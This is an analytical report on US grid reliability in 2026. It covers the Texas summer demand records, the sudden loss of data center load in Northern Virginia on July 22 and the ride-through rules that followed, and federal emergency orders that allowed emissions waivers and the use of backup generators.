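The charge rewards users for cutting demand at an hour when the grid no longer needs much help. At 5 p.m. on July 22, Texas had over 20 GW to spare and power cost less than $30. At 10 p.m., when the batteries were running down, 4CP gave users no reason to cut. But the charge was originally meant to limit how many transmission lines Texas has to build for a few hours of extreme load, and those hours still come in the late afternoon.

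Texas policymakers are considering whether large users avoid too much of the cost. If the state needs new lines partly because of data centers and miners, other customers may pay for those lines. One proposal would base charges on the peak interval in each of the 12 months. Each interval would be worth a third as much as now if total charges stayed the same, and users would have to watch for peaks all year.

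### August: more heat and weak wind

The heat continued in August. Dallas had its third-warmest August since 1899, with no measurable rain and temperatures of 109 degrees on August 23 and 24, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review* (2026).

Load stayed high day and night. *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026) reports that load averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week ending August 22. The highest weekly average in 2023 was 70.0 GW, and all six weeks ending between July 25 and August 29 exceeded it. Daily peaks in August averaged 87.8 GW, more than 2 GW above the single-day record set in 2023, and fell below that record on only five days.

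Load did not pass the July 22 peak, although forecasts had suggested it would. Rosenthal and Hast reported on August 18 that ERCOT expected load to break the record every day from August 20 to 24, eventually by nearly 1 GW. But Modo Energy's *ERCOT*, an analysis of two August evenings, puts the peaks on August 23 and 26 at around 90 GW and describes the rest of that week as similar. Utility Dive (2026) still gave July 22 as the date of the record on September 8.

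IEEFA adds to the confusion by writing that the grid "set new peaks in July and August". The same text, published on November 2, calls 91,089 MW on July 22 the current record. The August records it mentions cover the whole month, such as 54.4 million megawatt-hours of generation, the most in any month.

Load on August 23 was unusually high for a Sunday, when many offices are closed. It exceeded the weekend record set before this summer, 85,116 MW, by about 5 GW.

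The two evenings that Modo Energy examined were harder on the grid than July 22, even though load was slightly lower:

| | July 22 | August 23 | August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 91.3 GW | About 90 GW | About 90 GW |
| Highest net load | 75.7 GW | Just over 75 GW | 74.6 to 76 GW |
| Highest real-time price | $378 | $561 | $781 |
| Time of highest price | About 10 p.m. | 9 p.m. | 10:15 p.m. |

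Modo Energy gives two different figures for net load on August 26, so that evening may or may not have beaten the July record.

On August 23, the main problem was that an unusual number of the plants ERCOT can normally call on at any time had broken down. Outages at these plants rose by about 3 GW after the day-ahead market closed and peaked at 11.0 GW, close to the 11.7 GW that ERCOT models as its worst case. Wind farms also produced less than forecast, with 8.6 GW at 8 p.m. instead of 14.8 GW.

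On August 26, the batteries started the evening with too little energy. That morning, congestion on lines in South Texas had pushed up prices there, and batteries sold 9.9 gigawatt-hours before noon, four times the usual amount. They would normally have recharged at midday, but wind output had fallen below 2 GW and power cost twice as much as usual, so many owners waited. Battery output peaked at 8:05 p.m., and the price kept rising for another two hours.

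Congestion made that evening worse, and prices in the southern and western zones differed by as much as $300. By contrast, few lines had reached their limits on July 22, when load was high almost everywhere at once.

### Proof that new supply works, or a warning

On July 30, Doug Lewin, who works on Texas energy markets for Google, wrote that PJM had declared an emergency when it neared its record, while Texas had passed its old record seven times that month with "No emergencies, not even close." Lewin credited solar power for the difference.

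The comparison with PJM is fair on the main point. Solar supplied almost a third of Texas load at the peak, while wind and solar together supplied about 8 percent of PJM's load on July 2. PJM also had to ask customers to cut their demand by about 6 GW that evening.

But PJM and ERCOT declare emergencies differently. PJM can declare an EEA 1 on a forecast alone, while ERCOT bases a low-reserve watch on the reserves it measures at the time. Solar farms elsewhere in PJM also would not have removed the transmission limit that caused its worst problems on July 2.

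IEEFA, a research group that supports the shift to renewable energy, uses prices to make the same case. Between June and September 2023, the day-ahead price rose above $125 on 75 days and above $1,000 on 20 of them. In the same months of 2026, it rose above $125 on five days and never exceeded $229. Over those three years, solar capacity in ERCOT nearly doubled to 41.2 GW, and battery capacity grew from 5.1 to 21.6 GW.

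However, day-ahead prices don't reflect the hardest evenings. They stayed below $100 on both August 23 and August 26, when real-time prices reached several times that level. On balance, the August evenings still support IEEFA's conclusion, because real-time prices stayed below $800 despite high load, weak wind and nearly the worst outages ERCOT plans for. Batteries again contributed heavily, setting a new output record of 13,255 MW on August 23.

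At a state senate hearing on July 29, Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said the grid had "no issue hitting that peak". But regulators also told senators that Texas needs more gas plants for the hours after sunset. Their concern has a precedent. On September 6, 2023, almost a month after that year's peak, ERCOT declared an EEA 2 when demand was high and wind output was low.

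The low prices that helped customers have also cut battery owners' earnings. Modo Energy's *ERCOT July 2026 benchmark* (2026) reports that the average daily price gap between the cheapest and most expensive hours was 36 percent smaller than in July 2025, despite the heat. In May, batteries earned 64 percent less than a year earlier. If earnings stay low, investors may build fewer batteries. Enverus expects new supply in Texas to slow in 2027.

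Demand could grow much faster than it has so far. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told the senators that peak load could reach about 175 GW by 2032, nearly double the July record. Utility Dive cites a lower ERCOT projection of 154 GW by 2035 and a forecast of 120 GW in 2030 from the consultancy Ascend Analytics. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the proposed data centers will be built, and the governor has paused new connections.

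Ascend Analytics expects a shortage of power plants to hold back demand. It estimates that more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking a connection will not have matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). This need not cause blackouts, since Texas can make these users wait or bring their own power.

Local transmission limits may become a problem before statewide supply does. Before the summer, ERCOT was considering 26 new plans for lines that could overload if other equipment failed, which would increase the number of such plans by 42 percent. Most of the new plans could require ERCOT to cut off customers in the affected area, even if the rest of the state had power to spare.

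More solar farms would further reduce strain on the grid in the afternoon, but they would do little at 10 p.m. Texas batteries held about 25 gigawatt-hours on a typical day this summer, enough for roughly two hours at their record output. If new data centers drew a constant 10 GW, they would use 40 gigawatt-hours between 8 p.m. and midnight.

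## July 22: data centers in Northern Virginia drop off the grid

On July 22, about ten hours before the Texas record, a transmission line failed in Northern Virginia and data centers switched to backup power without warning, removing about 3.8 GW of load from PJM's grid. This left PJM with too much supply for its load, whereas the summer's heat waves threatened it with too little. PJM describes the sudden loss of load as the largest such event in its history.

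A sudden loss of load is dangerous because power plants keep generating electricity that customers are no longer using. Operators can forecast most changes in demand and adjust supply over several hours. On July 22, they had minutes to absorb a change larger than the 3.5 GW of primary reserve that PJM holds against a sudden loss of supply.

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. According to Dominion, a wire pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. The sleeve had overheated, apparently because bolts on the connection were not properly tightened. Hot weather did not cause the event. A poor connection resists current and can overheat in any weather, and the event occurred just before 8 a.m., when PJM's load was nearly 40 percent below its July 2 peak.

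### From the broken line to the lost load

The loose wire caused a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line near Ashburn. Circuit breakers isolated the line within two or three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, as Dominion had designed them to do. They then reconnected it automatically to see whether the fault had cleared. This practice, called reclosing, restores a line quickly after a lightning strike or a brush with a branch. But this fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage. Dominion's log gives the following sequence:

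| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line fails, and an immediate attempt to reconnect it fails too |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | One attempt from each end fails |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the line stays off |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |

PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage after the first group of data centers disconnected. That is plausible, but the second wave also came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line. Dominion links the transfers to the reconnection attempts in general, so repeated voltage dips may have contributed to both waves.

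The exact timing is also uncertain. PJM's total load was lowest at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's log. At least one set of times may be wrong, or some load may have dropped off the grid and returned between the two waves.

The surplus power flowed to PJM's neighbors, and net exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. PJM ordered power plants to reduce output and brought its imbalance back within the permitted limit in nine minutes; the reliability standard allows 30 minutes. The data centers returned to grid power within half an hour.

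No blackout followed, but customers in Northern Virginia reported flickering lights and noises from air conditioners and refrigerators, according to the head of Ting Labs, whom McLaughlin quotes. The company's network of 1.4 million electrical sensors recorded the largest voltage swings in Virginia and Maryland and detected the change in frequency across the whole eastern grid.

### Four figures for the lost load

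Accounts of July 22 give totals from about 3 to more than 4 GW:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 3 GW | Press figure from the same day, based on PJM operations data |
| 3,779 MW | Drop in PJM's total load, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Drop in the Dominion zone's load, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 4,069 MW | The two waves in Dominion's log added together |

The early figure was a rounded minimum, so it does not contradict the later ones. It may have come from readings that missed the lowest point. PJM's total load fell by 90 MW less than load in the Dominion zone did, probably because demand elsewhere was rising as people started their day. The two waves add up to 200 MW more than Dominion's own total, which suggests that the wave estimates are rough or that some load returned between the waves.

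The Dominion figure is the best estimate of how much power the data centers stopped drawing, because it leaves out changes in the rest of PJM. It equals 22 percent of the zone's load at the time. PJM (2026) also used "nearly 3.9 GW" when it proposed new rules in November.

### How a data center switches itself off the grid

Data centers continuously monitor their incoming voltage because even a brief dip can crash servers. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens when the voltage leaves the accepted range. An electronic switch operates within a fraction of a cycle, and batteries take over so that the servers keep running. The system then signals the backup generators to start, since the batteries are meant to supply power only until the generators can take over.

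If the dip is brief, the site can return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also count disturbances to detect an unreliable grid. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the site stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

These settings make sense for a single building, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and losing a rack of servers can be very expensive. They cause trouble when many large sites with similar equipment detect the same dip and disconnect together. In a shortage, PJM's emergency procedure gives large users 15 minutes to switch to their generators, but on July 22 the data centers disconnected within about 90 seconds of the line failure, without being asked.

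### Why frequency and voltage both rise

A sudden drop in demand raises the grid's frequency, just as a shortage of power lowers it. Steam, gas or water keeps pushing the turbines as hard as before, but the generators have less load to work against, so they speed up. On July 22 the frequency reached 60.092 hertz. The deviation was small because all the generators on the eastern grid, from the Plains to the Atlantic, shared the surplus.

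Voltage depends more on local conditions. It drops along a transmission line when power flows are heavy, so utilities install capacitors near large loads to raise it. In a hypothetical example, a line starts at 235 kilovolts, loses 12 on the way and gains 7 from capacitors, so customers' substations receive 230. If most of the load disconnects, the line might lose only 4 kilovolts. The capacitors still add 7, so the voltage at the substations rises to 238.

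High voltage can damage equipment and drive more data centers off the grid. In the minutes after the line failed, several capacitors near the data centers switched off, some automatically, and Dominion connected two reactors, which lower the voltage. Power plants also helped lower it, and those near the data centers did more than those farther away.

The same loss would probably be harder to handle on a mild spring night. Data center load barely drops then, but many plants run near their minimum output, so they have less room to cut production.

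A larger loss is also possible with existing data centers. Dominion puts the maximum load of the Loudoun County cluster at about 4.2 GW and that of Prince William County at about 2.2 GW. Together these come to 6.4 GW, though the two may not peak at the same time. The loss on July 22 was about three-fifths of that total.

### The earlier disconnections

PJM had seen two similar events in the Dominion zone, on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025. Each removed about 1,500 MW, so the 2026 event was about two and a half times as large. NERC investigated the 2024 event, and Savalia's summary of its findings shows how closely the two July events match:

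| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | Lightning arrester on a 230 kV line | Wire connection on a 230 kV line |
| Short circuits | Six in 82 seconds | At least six in 81 seconds |
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Return to grid power | Hours, for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

In 2024, about 1,260 MW of the load dropped off the grid at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours. NERC traced this to the settings that count disturbances. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of the load.

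The faster return in 2026 suggests that fewer sites needed someone to reconnect them by hand, or that their staff acted more quickly. Either would be an improvement, although a sudden return of several gigawatts can unbalance the grid again if operators do not expect it.

Other grids have had smaller events with larger effects for their size. Owens, who runs an energy and AI data platform, lists eight in Texas between November 2020 and March 2023, in which an industrial site on the Gulf Coast cut its demand by 400 to 700 MW after nearby faults. Frequency there rose as high as 60.11 hertz, higher than in PJM on July 22, because the Texas grid is much smaller. Changing the settings on its motor drives and controls helped the site stay connected. In Ireland, four data center disconnections grew from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025.

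The Texas industrial site suggests that new settings can solve at least part of the problem in Virginia without new power lines or plants.

### Too sensitive or badly coordinated?

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, blamed the data centers' settings. He told the committee on August 6 that the breakers had cleared the fault normally, and said of the data centers, "we feel they are disconnecting too early." In September, the American Public Power Association quoted David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, as calling this type of operation "unsustainable."

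Savalia, who works in the industry but was giving a personal view and not speaking for Amazon, argues in POWER Magazine that data center designers and utilities never coordinated their protection systems, and that the equipment itself is not too sensitive. A counter that trips after three dips will disconnect a site during a routine series of reclosing attempts, but designers cannot allow for that series unless they know the utility's practice. Savalia wants utilities to publish their reclosing practices and data centers to stop using the counters that keep them off the grid for hours.

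The timing on July 22 somewhat supports this explanation. PJM's exports had not yet jumped at 7:56:15, six seconds after the line failed and the first attempt to reconnect it. Dominion logged the first wave only after two more attempts. If the equipment could not tolerate a single dip, most of the load should have disconnected at once. However, delays in PJM's readings could explain some of the gap, and Ting Labs describes the loss as instantaneous.

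In practice the two views are similar. A counter set to three is too strict for a line that can dip six times in 82 seconds, whoever should have noticed the mismatch. Savalia also concedes much of PJM's case and writes that the industry should fix its settings before regulators impose them. But according to the article, some existing data centers cannot ride through such disturbances at all, and some of the necessary design changes would take years.

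### What the new rules would require

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. PJM has dealt with poor ride-through before, when wind and solar farms disconnected during minor faults. It adopted voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019, but it wants binding rules for data centers.

In a September draft, PJM (2026) proposed minimum times that data centers and other large computing sites would have to stay connected. The rules would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more.

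| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Above 120 percent | None |
| 110 to 120 percent | 1 second |
| 90 to 110 percent | No limit |
| 80 to 90 percent | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80 percent | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50 percent | 0.25 seconds |

A site could still draw less power from the grid during a deep voltage dip and use its batteries. But it would have to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier load within two seconds after the voltage recovered. The draft would also ban schemes that disconnect a site only because they have counted a certain number of disturbances. If equipment limits made a counter necessary, the site would have to tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds.

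These limits would have covered the dips on July 22, since each short circuit lasted no more than 50 milliseconds. They would do less to prevent disconnections caused by high voltage, because a site could disconnect after one second above 110 percent of normal voltage. But if the first group of data centers had stayed connected, the voltage would probably not have risen as it did.

Texas already has such rules. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reported their approval in July, and they took effect on August 1. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) notes that the Texas voltage rules exempt many older sites, including those in operation by November 14, 2025. PJM's draft would also cover existing sites, which matters more in Virginia because so many data centers are already there.

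### The federal order and what NERC left for 2027

On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centers and similar loads by December 31. NERC had already planned to file by that date, but the order made the deadline binding. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

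Until then NERC had relied on guidance and alerts. In May it issued its highest level of alert on the subject, but data centers did not have to register with NERC or follow its enforceable standards.

The first phase deals mostly with information and coordination. NERC (2026) lists draft standards on connection studies, computer models, operating data, communications, protection and disturbance recording. The list omits minimum requirements for voltage and frequency ride-through, which PJM expects in 2027. Planners could therefore learn the voltage at which a data center will disconnect, but no national rule would yet set a limit. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a NERC draft paper recommends using the Texas rules as a baseline for the later phase.

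NERC also narrowed the group of sites its standards would cover. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* gives the April threshold as 20 MW at 60 kilovolts. Walton's (2026) *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* reports that it had risen to 50 MW at 100 kilovolts by the time the standards passed their final ballot in October. The change spares smaller operators the paperwork, but a cluster of 40 MW sites could still disconnect from the grid at the same time.

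NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, December 2, 2026). PJM filed its ride-through proposal on November 16.

Even if FERC approves PJM's rules quickly, most existing data centers may not have to comply before the summer of 2027. The September draft gave them until at least November 2027, and PJM was considering extensions. But PJM could order a site to comply within 90 days if it found the site was contributing to unstable voltage or a cascading loss of load.

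## Federal emergency orders issued for the heat

From May to September 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued 12 short-term emergency orders to grid operators and utilities that feared running out of power, nearly all of them during heat waves. PJM received six, Duke Energy four and SPP two. At first, each order either let power plants exceed their pollution limits or let the operator switch data centers to their own generators. From mid-July, every order did both. Power plants made heavy use of the permission to exceed their limits in July, but there is no public record of a grid operator switching a data center to its own generators.

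### What Section 202(c) allows

All 12 orders rest on Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It lets the Secretary of Energy require whatever temporary generation, delivery or connection of electricity the Secretary judges will best meet an emergency. An emergency can result from war, a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or of the plants, transmission lines, fuel or water needed to supply it, or "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes this authority as broad enough to cover almost any temporary change in how the grid operates.

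The department's 1981 rules are narrower. A utility may rely on an emergency order during an unexpected shortage, but it "must solve long-term problems itself".

A grid operator or utility usually applies in writing, with a load forecast and a list of the steps it has already taken. The law does not require an application, and Wright has also acted without one to stop old plants from retiring. The American Public Power Association reported that in January he told operators they could ask for help "even merely by phone call". SPP requested the July 26 order verbally, according to the Department of Energy. The public files for SPP's first two orders contain only the orders, so SPP's reasons are harder to check than PJM's, which appear in letters of several pages.

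Congress added rules on pollution in 2015. A plant that breaks an environmental limit because of an emergency order does not violate the law. Such an order may apply only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and it must keep environmental harm as low as practicable. It expires after 90 days at most, but the department can renew it as often as it considers necessary. No permission issued for the heat reached the 90-day limit, and the longest continuous one, SPP's, lasted 16 days with its extension.

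In September 2026, a federal appeals court interpreted the law more narrowly in a case about a Michigan coal plant, holding that an emergency must be a risk to the grid "that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". An order for a heat wave forecast for the same week fits that description much better than an order to keep a plant from retiring. Permission to exceed pollution limits fits especially well, because PJM cannot suspend a plant's environmental permit.

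The department rarely used Section 202(c) for heat before 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists five heat events that led to orders from 2000 through 2025 and ten in 2026. It sometimes counts one heat wave twice because two regions needed orders, but the increase is still large.

### Permission to exceed pollution limits

An emissions waiver lets listed power plants keep running after they reach a limit in their environmental permits. The limits cover pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, as well as wastewater and fuel use. Some plants are also limited to a fixed number of running hours. In its July 13 application, PJM told the department that some of these plants had few hours left.

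Many permits limit a plant's total emissions over the past 30 days or 12 months, but emissions during an order do not count toward these totals. For example, a hypothetical plant may emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides in any 12 months and has already emitted 95. If it emits another 10 tons during a heat wave while under an order, its official total stays at 95, and it can emit 5 more tons after the order ends. Without this rule, the plant would have to shut down until enough of its older emissions dropped out of the 12-month total. The rule keeps plants available for the next heat wave, but they never have to make up for the extra pollution.

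Grid operators can add plants to an order's list while the order is in force. The Department of Energy's file on PJM's early July waiver lists five updates in five days. PJM made its July 2 update at 5:15 p.m., 15 minutes after it declared a Level 2 Energy Emergency Alert. PJM listed only units whose owners did not object.

### Permission to use data centers' generators

The backup generation order is much newer. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Wright offered grid operators access to generators that normally run only when a customer's own power fails, in the Department of Energy letter *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (2026). The department estimates that more than 35 GW of backup capacity is available nationwide. E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* quotes him as calling it "just nuts" that pollution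 rules kept the generators idle.

ERCOT received the first such order on January 24, according to the Department of Energy, and PJM's followed two days later. ERCOT could use the backup generators only after it had deployed nearly all the reserves and other services available in its market (ERCOT, 2026). The summer orders also let an operator call on backup generators only as a last resort, just before or during a Level 3 Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 3).

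The orders exclude generators that serve a critical need. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) names hospitals, 911 call centers, water and wastewater plants, air traffic control, defense sites and gas pipelines, among others. It also bars operators from counting the generators as a capacity resource, so PJM cannot use them to meet its long-term need for power plants.

### The heat orders from May to September

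Every order number begins with 202-26, so the table gives only the last digits. The dates come from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). "Waiver" means permission to exceed pollution limits, and "backup" means permission to use customers' generators.

| Order | Applicant | In force | Permission | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | PJM | May 18–20 | Backup | None |
| 27 | Duke Energy | June 11–12 | Waiver | Unclear |
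| 32, extended as 32A | PJM | June 30–July 6 | Waiver | Units totaling 3.25 GW |
| 33, extended as 33A | PJM | June 30–July 7 | Backup | Two warnings, no action |
| 34 | Duke Energy | July 2–6 | Waiver | Unclear |
| 35 | PJM | July 14–21 | Both | Waiver: units totaling 5.47 GW; backup: none |
| 36 | SPP | July 20–21 | Both | Waiver: unclear; backup: none |
| 37, extended as 37A | SPP | July 26–August 10 | Both | None by July 27; later use unclear |
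| 41 | PJM | September 1–8 | Both | Unclear |
| 43 | Duke Energy | September 3–8 | Both | Unclear |
| 45 | PJM | September 17–18 | Both | Unclear |
| 48 | Duke Energy | September 18–21 | Both | Unclear |

The Congressional Research Service attributes PJM's September 17 order to a shortage of generation, not heat. It counts seven backup generation orders for the summer, while the department lists nine from May to September, plus two extensions. The Service may be using a narrower definition of summer.

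PJM asked for its two early July permissions separately, on June 27 and June 29. By mid-July it had combined them in a single request, which Dajewski listed among the successes of that heat wave.

The Department of Energy twice granted more time than the applicant requested. PJM asked to keep its backup authority through July 6 and received it through July 7. Duke Energy asked for an order covering September 3 to 5, when it expected load of about 22.3 GW. The department's *Order No. 202-26-43* (2026) runs through September 8 because forecasts for parts of South Carolina were above 100 degrees.

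### How much the power plants used their waivers

Most of the plants PJM listed never exceeded a limit. Dajewski gives the figures for early and mid-July, which PJM collected from the plants' owners. The averages and percentages are calculated from these figures.

| | Early July (order 32) | Mid-July (order 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Units covered | 594 | 609 |
| Capacity covered | 20.4 GW | 25.3 GW |
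| Units that exceeded a limit | 94 | 23 |
| Capacity of those units | 3.25 GW | 5.47 GW |
| Share of covered capacity | 16 percent | 22 percent |
| Average size of those units | 35 MW | 238 MW |
| Total hours above limits | 1,107 | 692 |
| Average hours per unit | 12 | 30 |

In early July, many small units, most of them probably peaker plants, exceeded their limits for about half a day each. In mid-July, a few large units exceeded theirs for more than a day each. Multiplying capacity by average hours gives at most about 38 gigawatt-hours in early July and 165 in mid-July. The estimate is rough because the large units may have run for more or fewer hours than the small ones. But it suggests that plants produced several times as much electricity while exceeding their limits in mid-July, even though that heat wave was milder.

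One possible reason is that plants had used up more of their yearly allowances by then. Owners may also have been unsure when the waiver applied. Dajewski listed communication about the waiver's scope among the challenges, and PJM had to tell owners that it needed the plants from July 15 through July 17.

The capacity figures overstate how much the waivers helped at any one moment. They include every unit that exceeded a limit at any time over several days, and some of those units could have run at reduced output without a waiver. Still, the waivers probably mattered. At the July 15 peak, PJM had about 3.5 GW to spare before imports and exports. Without any of the 5.47 GW, it would have been about 2 GW short and would have had to call on demand response or cut its exports to MISO.

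It is less clear that every hour was necessary. PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) for July 6 lists two units that relied on the waiver that day. Wagner Unit 4, near Baltimore, ran for one hour and a unit at Cordova, in Illinois, ran for all 24. The last hot weather alert had expired the night before. Bryson (2026) asked for the extra days in *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order 202-26-32*. He expected load of 140 GW on July 5, far below the July 2 peak, but worried that equipment would break down after a week of heat.

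Earlier waivers sometimes set the hours in advance. In September 2023, the department gave Texas a waiver covering 17 units for four hours on each of two days, when it expected demand to be highest. The 2026 orders applied around the clock and let the operator decide which hours were necessary. That is more practical when plants fail without warning, as they did on July 2, but it makes the legal limit on hours harder to enforce.

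### Has any operator used a backup generation order?

PJM held backup authority on 17 days from May through July. In its July log, PJM recorded two backup generator warnings, on July 2 and 3, and no action. PJM and SPP both told Hoplamazian in late July that they had not used the authority. PJM came closest to using it on the evening of July 2, when conditions "nearly compelled" it to act, according to the July 3 extension order.

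The only claim that backup generation was used under an emergency order concerns a cold spell in Florida. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) states that backup generation "was used in February" under three orders for that state. The American Public Power Association also counts three Florida orders that covered backup units.

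The department has published little evidence for the claim. One of the three orders went to the Orlando Utilities Commission for 55 MW of backup generators. In a later order, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that the utility had "leveraged" its winter orders, but the only output it cited was from Stanton Unit 1, a coal plant. Another order, for the Florida Municipal Power Agency, covered "certain backup generating units" in its area, which may not have belonged to data centers.

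Some backup generators therefore probably ran on a small scale in Florida. As of October 1, the Congressional Research Service still described the extent of their use in emergencies as unclear. Operators must report any use to the department within a day, but the orders do not require anyone to publish those reports.

Other customers' generators probably did run in PJM on July 2 and 3, outside the federal order, as part of emergency demand response.

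### How an order would reach a data center

PJM does not communicate directly with most data centers, because they are customers of local utilities. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), issued in January, says that PJM contacts the companies that own the transmission lines, which contact the local utilities, which then contact the data centers. Transmission owners asked that the messages go through the account representatives who already deal with each large customer.

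Suppose PJM is still 800 MW short in Northern Virginia at 6 p.m. after using every plant and all demand response. Dominion already knows from the warning how much load it may have to move. PJM issues the backup generator action on a call to all transmission owners. Dominion owns the transmission lines and supplies many homes and businesses, so it can contact some data centers itself. Reaching data centers where a cooperative runs the local lines takes one more call. Under PJM's draft manual, the 15-minute limit starts with PJM's own call, so each later call uses up part of that time.

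The data center then switches from the grid to its generators, most of which burn diesel. If the site does not switch by itself, the utility may be able to force it to. In his June 27 application, Bryson asked the department to make clear that utilities could disconnect large users from grid power. He defined large users as sites with a peak load of at least 50 MW at one connection point.

The site stays on its generators until the emergency ends, and it has to coordinate its return with the transmission owner, which prevents several large sites from coming back at once. The next morning, the utility sends PJM a list of the generators that PJM ordered to run, and PJM forwards it to the department. The data center may be able to recover its costs through FERC-approved rates.

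In its January notice, PJM warned that the grid can move quickly from demand response to EEA 3, and it advised data centers to follow its alerts on a public app. On July 2, the backup generator warning came 32 minutes after PJM declared an EEA 2.

PJM was also still finding out how much backup capacity it had. In slides from April, PJM (2026) asked utilities to report by May 12 how many megawatts they could switch in each zone, and how fast. It scheduled an emergency drill for May 19, which turned out to be the day of the May peak. By the time of a later presentation, PJM (2026) was considering better tools for locating the generators.

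In the accident of July 22, data centers in the Dominion zone moved nearly 3.9 GW onto backup power within about 90 seconds, which shows that the equipment can switch much faster than the procedure requires. But the sites returned to the grid within half an hour, so the accident did not show whether they could stay on backup power for as long as the July 2 warning, which lasted almost three hours. Losing the load all at once also raised frequency and voltage, which is why an operator would want to move it in stages.

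### Cheap insurance against blackouts

Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told Hoplamazian that the orders are "probably a win-win". A data center pays to run its generators, but the grid avoids an outage and the company avoids blame for one.

The comparison with a blackout supports him. If Northern Virginia is 800 MW short, PJM can either move 800 MW of data centers onto their own generators, which keeps them working, or have utilities cut off 800 MW of other customers, including homes that would lose their air conditioning on one of the hottest evenings of the year. The generators already exist, and an order the operator never uses does almost no harm.

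In its May announcement, the department said power outages cost $44 billion a year. That figure covers outages in general, so it is a poor measure of the orders' value. Data center generators cannot help when a storm brings down a local line or a neighborhood cable overheats.

Grid operators also have good reason to apply for orders early. On July 20, SPP's western area went from its first alert to EEA 3 in 29 minutes, and SPP did not yet have an order. PJM avoided that risk in July by applying before the heat peaked. In September it applied after the hot weather had arrived and it had declared an EEA 1 for the same day.

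### Air pollution near data centers

The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, objects that the orders let data centers run dirty generators next to people's homes. Its *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026) describes most of the generators as "Tier 2" diesel units, an older and less strict emissions class. Under an order, they could run without their usual time limits. The group adds that Maryland and some other places exempt backup generators from the full review required for power plants, partly because officials expect them to run rarely.

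The concern is reasonable, especially in Northern Virginia, where so many sites are close together. Nitrogen oxides from diesel engines also help form smog, which is worst on hot, sunny days. But running the generators for a few hours a year would add much less pollution than using them regularly, and through July PJM's orders had not led to any generator use.

Power plants caused extra pollution under the two July waivers, which together allowed 1,799 unit-hours of operation above permit limits. Neither PJM nor the department gave a figure for the emissions in the documents that describe this use. The orders make data centers' backup generators the last resort, so power plants exceed their limits first, although an operator could in principle use the generators to avoid that.

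### When an emergency power becomes routine

The Center for Progressive Reform wrote on June 30 that emergency orders for backup generation were "likely to become a norm" and that PJM was about to receive its third of the year. PJM had received seven by mid-October, not counting extensions. The latest ran from October 13 to 16, well after the summer heat.

PJM expected to use the procedure regularly. In its April slides it described the procedure as an option "going forward when needed", and in its later presentation it expected data center growth to make the procedure more important. In June it created a new warning, the capacity advisory, for approaching power shortages. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM's earlier capacity emergencies had come during region-wide hot or cold weather alerts. The new advisory suggests that PJM now expects some shortages in ordinary weather.

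This is hard to reconcile with the department's 1981 rule that utilities must solve their long-term problems themselves. In the July 3 order, Wright based the emergency partly on an "abrupt, unexpected increase" in demand compared with earlier forecasts. Yet before the summer, PJM had planned for a load of 169.1 GW, slightly more than the July 2 peak. He also cited data center growth, plant retirements and delayed projects, which are real causes of thin margins but developed over several years.

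Junbo Zhao, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that backup generators are not a long-term solution. He would add power plants and technology that relieves congested power lines, and he would have data centers and grid operators coordinate more closely.

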